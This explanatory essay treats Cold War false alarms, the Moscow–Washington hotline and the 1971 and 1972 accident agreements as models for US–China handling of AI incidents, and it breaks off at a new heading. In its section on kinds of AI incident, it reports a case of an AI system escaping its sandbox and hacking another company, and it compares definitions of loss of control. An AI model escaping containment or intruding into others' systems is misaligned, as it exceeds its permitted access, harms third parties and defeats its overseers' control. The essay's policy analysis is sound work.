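# Cold War false alarms and accident agreements as models for handling AI incidents between rival powers

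## Why accidents between armed rivals are dangerous

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear missiles ready to fire at the other within minutes, and each watched constantly for the other's missiles. Both had false alarms, which are warnings of attack when no attack is under way, and both had accidents that they had to explain to the other side. They responded with hotlines (standing direct links between governments or militaries for use in a crisis) and with accident agreements, under which rivals notify each other of accidents or follow rules to prevent them, without limiting their weapons. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious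 harm.

An accident inside one country is mostly that country's problem. It becomes dangerous for both countries when a rival with weapons ready sees part of it and has little time to decide what it means. Missile warning is the clearest case, and much of the vocabulary for describing such accidents comes from it.

### How missile warning works

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect missile launches and report them to leaders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it in mid-course. The military wants both because they fail in different ways. For example, solar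 glare can set off an infrared sensor but does not produce a missile-like signal on radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains the official term, "dual phenomenology", which means using two independent sources that work on different physical principles.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how a warning of attack reaches the US president. When one type of sensor detects a possible attack, operators hold a "missile display conference" to investigate. If a second type of sensor agrees, they hold a "threat assessment conference". The president and the secretary of defense join a "missile attack conference" to decide whether to fire back only if that assessment has high confidence. Almost all alarms end at the first step. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report in *Appendix and Supplement*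 that between 1977 and 1983 the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, and no more than two threat assessment conferences in any year. They knew of no American missile attack conference.

All of this has to fit into the flight time of a missile. The Congressional Research Service, in its primer on the authority to launch nuclear forces, puts that at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half as long from a submarine near the American coast. After the time for detection, conferring and transmitting orders, some analysts leave the president less than 10 minutes to take in the information and choose. Barrett and colleagues took their estimates from earlier research. Their best guesses are somewhat longer than that for land-based missiles and far shorter for submarine missiles:

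| Who receives the alarm | Apparent attack | Minutes to decide after one type of sensor reports | Minutes to decide after two types agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missiles | 20 (15 to 26) | 15 (8 to 23) |
| United States | Submarine missiles | 3 (0 to 6) | about 0 (0 to 3) |
| Russia | Land-based missiles | 16 (9 to 23) | 11 (2 to 20) |
| Russia | Submarine missiles | about 0 (0 to 1) | about 0 (0 to 1) |

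*Best guesses, with the pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets, rounded to whole minutes.*

Waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes when the missile is land-based, but it can take all the available time when the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

Leaders hurry because of one option, launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles on a report of attack, before any enemy warhead lands. Barrett and colleagues use the phrase only for a launch based on evidence from one type of sensor, and call a launch based on two types "launch under attack". The Canadian Pugwash Group points out that civilian writers commonly say "launch on warning" for what ought to be called "launch under attack". In the broad sense, both are launch on warning, since leaders act on a report before anything has exploded.

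Countries can choose not to launch on warning. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union considered the option in the late 1960s and rejected it. Its leaders could answer an alarm with a "preliminary command", which only opened the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union could wait because the American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy its force in a single strike, and it had to wait because its radars gave too little notice to do otherwise. Moscow never tried to explain this procedure to Washington. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a missile launch as a ground for nuclear use, though Podvig suspects that the wording may serve mainly to keep a potential attacker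 uncertain.

### Two errors, and three ways to an unwanted war

Leaders who receive an alarm can believe a false one or dismiss a real attack. Sensor operators can make similar errors on a smaller scale. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual, released under the Freedom of Information Act, from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. In the manual, reporting a missile that did not exist is a "false report", and failing to report a real one is a "mission failure". According to the manual, the balance between the two can be adjusted, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

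The balance between speed and accuracy in missile warning is a choice. Missiles aimed at troops in a regional war have short flights, so the manual allows more false reports in exchange for speed, because a soldier who takes shelter unnecessarily loses little. For warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, it requires reports that are "unambiguous", a standard that Hayes thinks real information seldom meets. The same satellites feed both systems, and Hayes worries that an error could now pass from the regional system up to the nuclear one within seconds.

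The two mistakes also have different consequences. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a president who believes a false alarm and fires starts a nuclear war. A president who dismisses a real attack may lose the land-based missiles and the command centres, but submarines at sea might still retaliate. Critics of launch on warning would give up the option for this reason. The Congressional Research Service reports their argument along with the reply that a president can always choose to wait, that having both choices strengthens deterrence, and that no president would be likely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. The disagreement depends on whether that last claim is true.

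A war can start because a weapon escapes its controls or because of a false alarm. In an accidental launch, equipment or procedure fails and a missile fires without anyone deciding to launch it. In an unauthorised launch, someone fires a missile without the authority to do so. Better locks, codes and custody rules help prevent both. They do not prevent what Barrett and colleagues call an inadvertent attack, in which the controls work but legitimate leaders order a launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. Weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time have all caused false alarms that could lead to such a belief. Preventing an inadvertent attack therefore requires better information.

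Inadvertent escalation is the broader term for a conflict that grows because one side misreads an act that was not meant to escalate it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes it as crossing a threshold that the actor considers harmless but the other side considers significant. Johnson takes three main causes from the political scientist Barry Posen: defensive measures that a rival finds threatening, the confusion of war, and military plans that favour the offensive. Johnson also warns that the categories of escalation can overlap. For example, a third party might hack a state's nuclear command network under a false flag, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a rival's first strike.

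### What an alarm is worth

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends on more than the quality of the sensors. It also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm came. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two. With A for an attack and W for a warning:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

P(A) is the prior, the chance of an attack before the warning. P(W | A) is the share of real attacks that the system detects, and P(W | no A) is the share of quiet periods in which it gives a false alarm. The result, P(A | W), is the chance that an attack is under way given that the alarm has sounded.

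Suppose a hypothetical warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. If the prior probability of an attack in calm times is 1 in 10,000 per period, a million periods would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and 999,900 quiet periods, which would produce about 1,000 false alarms. About 9% of the roughly 1,100 alarms would therefore be real. If a crisis raised the prior to 1 in 100, a million periods would produce 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 91% of alarms would be real.

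The sensors are no more reliable in a crisis than in a calm month. A leader who dismisses an alarm in a calm month but prepares to launch in a crisis may be reasoning correctly both times, and may still be wrong about one time in eleven in the crisis. This weakens the defence of launch on warning, which relies on a president doubting an ambiguous signal. Such doubt is plausible in calm times, when the odds favour a false alarm, but less so in a crisis.

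A second sensor helps a good deal, but less in a crisis. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and fails independently. If it detects nothing after the first raises an alarm, the chance of attack falls from 9% to about 0.1% in calm times. In a crisis it falls from 91% to about 9%, which is still a worrying risk for anyone deciding whether to wait. The sensors must also be independent, because if a single computer feeds both displays, one fault can produce both the alarm and its confirmation.

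Warning procedures could also make a false alarm more convincing during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who said that NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two of them justified a high-confidence report of attack. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to justify such a report. Even a sensor that stopped working without explanation could count as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it.

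Crisis procedures can also make alarms less reliable. The manual Hayes analyses normally requires operators at regional warning units to take two separate actions before a missile report goes out, but it lets a site commander drop one of them in a crisis or war. If this kind of shortcut raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1% to 1%, the probability that an alarm was real would fall from 91% to 50%. Leaders who still trusted the alarm as much as they did in peacetime would be far too confident that an attack was under way.

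RAND, an American research institute, notes a common assumption that leaders are more willing to launch on a credible-looking alarm during a crisis. It also points to the danger of a one-sided crisis, in which only one of the rivals thinks there is a crisis. That rival's leaders already think an attack is more likely, while the other side sees no reason to take special care over how its exercises or accidents look.

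These percentages are estimates rather than measurements. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford study of the same problem, warns that the evidence behind such probabilities may be thin and the figures "fuzzy". Barrett and colleagues found no historical case from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch in response to a convincing false alarm during a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The direction of the effect holds despite this uncertainty. Podvig recounts a Soviet officer's decision to treat a satellite alarm as false in September 1983. That decision later became famous largely because of the tension that autumn.

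### Three kinds of AI incident

Bayes' rule applies to any ambiguous event between rivals, including those caused by software. AI incidents come in at least three kinds, which raise different problems.

One kind of AI incident is an error in a military or intelligence tool. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that this was false and that AI had helped to produce the report. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst had misidentified the cargo and American forces had prepared to intercept the vessel. The account rests on four anonymous sources. If it is right, people began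 to plan around a bad report, much as they might have done with a bad radar track, and the software itself took no action.

In another kind of accident, a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, enters outsiders' computer systems. The victim sees an intrusion and has to find out whether a person ordered it. Envisioning's *Loss of control* (2026), a glossary entry, mentions a case in which an AI system broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked another company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it "a real loss of control incident".

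An AI incident should count as a loss of control only if the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. If a model breaks into a company's systems but stops when its developers shut it down, it has done harm, but they still had control of it. This is true even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Chinese and American writers define loss of control of AI differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) describes models that diverge so far from authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing university centre, applies the term if either the system fails to operate in line with human objectives or humans cannot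 effectively oversee it and intervene. Under the Chinese definition, a model that failed to operate in line with human objectives would qualify even if its owners shut it down within a minute. Neither text binds a government, but two officials on a call could use the same term for events of very different severity. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls for a clear, shared definition and finds that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

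The Cold War record suggests three questions about each kind of incident: how it would be disclosed, how a rival might misread it, and how it might escalate. Disclosure covers who tells the rival, how soon and in how much detail. In the case of the Chinese ship, the public learned of the error months later, from the press. A rival can misread an incident by taking a malfunction for an attack, or by accepting "malfunction" as the excuse for a deliberate attack. Telling the two apart requires attribution, which means finding out who or what caused an event and whether it was deliberate. Escalation depends on what each side does before attribution is complete. Had American sailors boarded the ship, they would have believed they were stopping a weapons shipment, while Beijing would have seen an armed boarding of a vessel that carried no such cargo.

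## The 1963 hotline and the first accident agreements

An explanation can calm a rival only if it arrives in time. In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to stop further deliveries. For the next two weeks the two governments had no quick, private way to explain themselves to each other.

### Messages in the missile crisis

On 26 October a messenger brought the US embassy in Moscow a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a way to end the crisis. It was delivered at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (9:43 a.m. in Washington), according to the heading of the embassy's telegram, reprinted in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962). The White House received the text at 9:15 p.m. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* attributes the delay of more than eleven hours to translating the letter, transmitting it and carrying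 it across Washington.

Before Kennedy had answered, a second message arrived with the added condition that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, an American reconnaissance aircraft was lost over Cuba that same day, and Kennedy decided to ignore the second message and answer the first. His brother Robert then secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed anyway.

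By then both leaders had begun to bypass their own diplomats. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) recounts that Khrushchev broadcast his reply on Radio Moscow on 27 October because the diplomatic route was too slow. A day later Kennedy answered another broadcast before he had the official text, as he told Khrushchev in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962). Radio was fast but public, so the leaders could not use it for concessions like the one Robert Kennedy had offered in private.

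Officials in both capitals concluded that neither government had wanted a nuclear war and that poor communication had brought one closer. The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had already proposed a direct link in 1958, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Both governments included versions of it in their disarmament plans in 1962. According to a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet version could not be separated from the rest of Moscow's programme for general disarmament, so it could not proceed while that programme was stalled.

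In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed the hotline as a standalone measure. The American paper warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response" (quoted in Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). Moscow accepted in April 1963, to Washington's surprise. The two sides signed the agreement in June, and the line opened on 30 August.

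### A teleprinter link

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, though people often picture a red telephone and even the Office of the Historian's summary of the missile crisis calls it a telephone link. American officials had first proposed a telephone, but a leader on the telephone could lose his temper, phrase something badly or have a poor interpreter. Simon and Simon explain that the planners thought text would give each side time to consider its words.

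The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) required each government to keep its end of the line working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. It did not require either government to send messages, reply to them or tell the truth in them.

The annex specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government translated the incoming text itself and could check the original wording. Each side needed the other's teleprinters to receive these messages, so each gave the other four sets.

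The encryption arrangements needed very little trust. The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. Each side produced the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and handed them to the other's embassy, which sent them home. Operators tested the line every hour. According to 27 East's *High-Stakes Hotline*, the Americans sent test messages on the even hours and the Soviets on the odd ones. A line that may stay idle for years needs regular testing, because otherwise nobody would learn of a fault until a crisis.

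When the first serious message arrived over the hotline in June 1967, the American terminal was still in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to have the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a privately run site. Later agreements added satellite circuits, fax and, from 2008, email.

### What the leaders sent

The Soviet Union and the United States used the hotline in 11 known episodes during the Cold War. Historians can properly read the messages from only one, the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 19 messages between 5 and 10 June, and the line also carried a copy of a telegram between their foreign ministers.

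Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, asked Washington to restrain Israel. It contained no news and no specific proposal, and Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the fighting began, to gain time. They point out that it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, but concede that Moscow may not have known this.

Johnson's reply addressed the premier as "Comrade Kosygin", the form Moscow's operators had given when their American counterparts asked how to address him. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The Soviet ambassador guessed what had happened, and no harm came of it.

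On 6 June the hotline carried messages faster than diplomats could act on them. The Soviet leadership seems to have settled the text of Kosygin's next message by about 3 a.m., but nobody sent it for another ten hours. Meanwhile, the American and Soviet ambassadors at the United Nations in New York were deadlocked over whether a ceasefire should require Israel to withdraw. A Soviet deputy foreign minister finally telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. The Soviet ambassador then accepted a ceasefire with no mention of withdrawal. Thompson thought the ambassador had given away something Kosygin wanted to keep, but Simon and Simon report that the new instructions allowed the concession as a fallback.

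One exchange that day settled a question of fact. Soviet media had claimed that American aircraft had joined in the Israeli attack. Johnson objected on the hotline, telling Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American aircraft in the fighting, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

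The case closest to an accident notice came on 8 June. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. A Soviet commander who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and explain where the aircraft were going. This was the first exchange the Americans had begun, and Kosygin learned of the attack from it. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson considered this the right use of the hotline, "to prevent a danger of war arising out of misunderstanding".

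Two days later Kosygin used the same line for an ultimatum. Israel was advancing into Syria, and he warned that unless it stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that those two words were there. Johnson's advisers worried that a polite reply might look like backing down, but Johnson sent a calm one anyway. According to McNamara, whose account Miller cites, Johnson also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Six messages passed in little more than three hours. Israel had captured the Golan Heights by then, and the tension eased when it stopped fighting.

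Kosygin's hotline message that morning is logged at 8:48 a.m., Johnson had it at 9:05, and his answer is logged at 9:30. The message took seventeen minutes to reach Johnson, compared with eleven hours in 1962. That was fast enough for a war developing over days, but it would have been of little use in a missile alarm, which can leave a president only minutes to decide.

The record for later years is thinner, and several of the known messages were meant to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, President Richard Nixon used the line to warn Moscow of "consequences neither of us want". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the purpose was to keep up the pressure. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the line again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but the most alarming Soviet message of that war, a warning on 24 October that Moscow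 might send troops to the region alone, went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. President Jimmy Carter used the hotline in March 1977, when there was no crisis, to try to advance arms talks. He said that his protest over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest message of his presidency.

The 1963 memorandum did not forbid any of this. A threat sent over a hotline may even be taken more seriously, because the recipient knows it comes from the other side's leader.

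### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The hotline let the two leaders explain an accident but did not require them to. The first American-Soviet accident agreement made some explanations mandatory. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the negotiations over numbers of nuclear weapons that began in 1969. Two working groups met alongside the main talks, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. Both finished before the main negotiators, and their agreements took effect on 30 September 1971. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text of the accident agreement, which has nine articles.

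Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which leaves the standard to each government. Neither had to reveal its locks or codes to the other or let the other inspect them.

Article 2, the core of the agreement, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. The inclusion of unexplained incidents is useful because it means a government cannot wait for its investigators to finish before it calls. But the duty to notify is narrow. It would not cover a bomber crash that scattered radioactive material with no prospect of a nuclear explosion, or a missile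 fire that the owner judged to carry no risk of war.

Article 3 requires each side to notify the other if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with that system or its communications, again only where this could create a risk of war. Here the duty falls on the alarmed government, which has to ask its suspected attacker for an explanation. In doing so, it reveals what its sensors can detect and that they may not be fully working. The article makes most sense for slower and stranger events, such as a jammed radar or an object in an odd orbit. If a missile appeared to be minutes away, few governments would take the time to send a teleprinter message.

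Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. Long test flights that stayed over Soviet soil, or went over the ocean in another direction, needed no notice. Later American-Soviet agreements closed much of this gap. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that more countries and private operators now launch missiles and space rockets, and that a nervous government could still mistake any of these launches for the start of an attack.

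Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. It requires each side to act "in such a manner as to reduce the possibility of its actions being misinterpreted". A government could do this without sending any message, for instance by keeping its bombers on the ground while it investigates an explosion. Each side may also share or request information, but neither is required to.

The remaining articles are procedural. Urgent messages go mainly by hotline (Article 6), while others may go through ordinary diplomatic channels. The two sides consult on problems and amendments (Article 7), the agreement has no end date (Article 8), and it took effect on signature (Article 9). The agreement provides for no inspections or penalties. Each government decides for itself whether an event "could create a risk" of war and therefore has to be reported.

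### Rules for ships and aircraft

Nuclear accidents of the kind covered by the 1971 agreement were rare, but American and Soviet warships routinely had close calls at sea. They followed each other to gather intelligence, and captains cut across each other's bows, aimed guns and sent aircraft low over decks. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Messages between heads of government were poorly suited to handling such incidents between captains.

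The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, left such matters to the navies. Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, stay well clear of each other and avoid hindering the other side's formations. They could still shadow each other but had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, though the text set no minimum distance. Crews were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, shine searchlights at its bridge or launch objects towards it. Pilots had to take special care near the other side's ships and aircraft and could not perform aerobatics over ships or practise attacks on them.

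The agreement also required captains to signal their intentions, using the international code of signals or others the two navies had agreed, so that a turn towards another ship was less likely to be mistaken for an attempt to ram it. Each side gave mariners notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that would endanger shipping or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, officers posted in each other's capitals. Delegations met every year to review complaints. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to protect civilian ships.

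John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that dangerous encounters at sea were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement is one plausible reason, since it set limits on what captains could do and their superiors had to answer complaints at the annual meetings. Better political relations in the 1970s are another, but relations had worsened by the time Lehman spoke, which counts against them as the whole explanation.

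A third explanation is harder to dismiss: the Soviet navy was growing into an ocean-going force with valuable ships of its own to protect, which may have given its commanders reasons both to sign the agreement and to behave more carefully without it. The counts also depend on which encounters captains chose to report. There was no comparable pair of rival navies without such an agreement, so researchers cannot separate these causes.

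The rules were also limited because better seamanship could not settle a dispute in which both sides acted on purpose. In February 1988, for example, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were exercising what they considered a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

### Why rivals could agree

A 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack ended without an agreement, and the disarmament plans of the early 1960s also failed. The United States and the Soviet Union succeeded with the hotline and the accident agreements, although neither trusted the other any more than before.

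Fear was part of the reason the superpowers made these agreements. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024), in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, find that the two sides did little together to reduce nuclear risk until the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. Each could then see that an accident might kill its own people, whichever side caused it. In June 1963, Kennedy spoke of a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war.

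The pacts also required little of either side. The hotline became possible once Washington had separated it from general disarmament, and the 1971 agreement was ready while negotiators were still arguing over missiles. Neither government had to give up weapons or admit inspectors to its bases under any of the three pacts. A government that suspected the other of cheating lost little by staying in, because its own forces were as strong as before. The naval agreement even let the two fleets keep spying on each other. American and Soviet officials signed it less than three weeks after the United States had mined the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

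Governments may stop at agreements that require little of them. Schelling complained in 1984 that the hotline had not led to many further preparations for calming a crisis. Miller counts the Incidents at Sea Agreement among the exceptions, along with the risk reduction centres that the superpowers set up a few years after Schelling's complaint.

### Whether hotlines have prevented a war

Johnson told Kosygin after the Six-Day War that the hotline had helped them ease the situation. Simon and Simon could only partly confirm this. The leaders did not use the line in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most, and one of its last messages was the Soviet ultimatum. The line's speed also had a drawback. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders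 were exchanging messages so quickly that the lunch came too late to inform them.

The hotline's speed may not have mattered for long, because by the late 1960s both countries' ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast. Simon and Simon therefore looked for another source of its value in their later article. They argue that a leader who uses the hotline acts as if the other leader can be trusted and invites the other to do the same. They think this can work when both leaders see the situation as a crisis, the exchange stays private between them, and they have no personal trust to fall back on.

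The idea would explain why Kosygin took Johnson's complaint about the press more seriously on the hotline than he had through the embassy, but it fits the ultimatum less well. The authors also acknowledge that their test is weak, because they studied two crises, 1967 and 1973, and both ended in cooperation. Finding out whether the hotline made the difference would require crises that ended badly, or similar ones in which nobody used it.

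There are almost no such cases. The superpowers never had another direct confrontation like Cuba, and Soviet records are scarce. Even the *Liberty* message, the best example, is weaker evidence than it seems. Johnson's officials were also informing Moscow through the embassies, and there is no evidence that the Soviet Union would have attacked the American aircraft if the hotline had been down.

Schelling thought a working hotline would matter most after a nuclear war had begun, because the two sides would need to talk in order to stop. The hotline has never been tested in that role. Desmond Ball, a strategist who studied the equipment, concluded in 1991 that it would probably not survive a nuclear exchange. A Chatham House study argued that hotlines work only when each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved.

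Miller accepts most of these criticisms but still calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having. That seems right because the hotline costs so little, though the long peace that followed doesn't prove that it worked.

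## Missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and September 1983

The 1971 accident agreement obliged each superpower to notify the other if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Between 1979 and 1983, both countries had false alarms that looked for a few minutes like the start of a nuclear attack. Historians know much more about the American ones because two senators investigated them at the time and the government later declassified memos that officials wrote within days of the alarms.

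### How often the American system raised an alarm

Four American command posts watched for missiles: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. Other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed its conclusions to the other posts. SAC officers could therefore check NORAD's conclusions about a submarine attack against the sensor data, but they depended on NORAD for radar data on land-based missiles.

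In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of alarm, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The 43 to 255 a year that Barrett and colleagues report seem to include only the conferences about possible threats. The routine conferences began with something real, such as a natural infrared source that resembled a rocket engine, or with operators repositioning a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its computers and communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year with no outside cause.

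Four alarms in those eighteen months reached the second level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two came from the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980. The other two began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a submarine missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in training from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the warning system projected an unusual spread of possible impact points for one of them.

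Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call about the October alarm at four in the morning. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The "chilling" experience made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

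### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow got into the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds from the sensors did not match the display. NORAD began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches,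 and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the attack to be false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

By then aircraft were taking off, including ten NORAD fighters and the president's airborne command post, which left Andrews Air Force Base without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also went on alert. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bombers and missiles were on full alert, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report that missile bases went on a low-level alert. Brown told Carter in a top secret memo that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his account is the better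 evidence because he was writing secretly to the person who most needed to know.

The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually be about the alarm of June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places these calls on 9 November 1979, but officers dismissed that alarm within six minutes, which left little time for three calls. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig 2023) connects the story with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began shortly before 2:30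 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour. Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored that night's conference call. Gates's missile numbers do not quite match either alarm.

Nobody fully established the cause. NORAD had been testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live display. Many accounts still repeat the incorrect explanation Pentagon officials gave reporters, that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of money.

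Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because the system had corrected its errors "before they cascade in a dangerous way". He also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible, which was true of that particular fault.

### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

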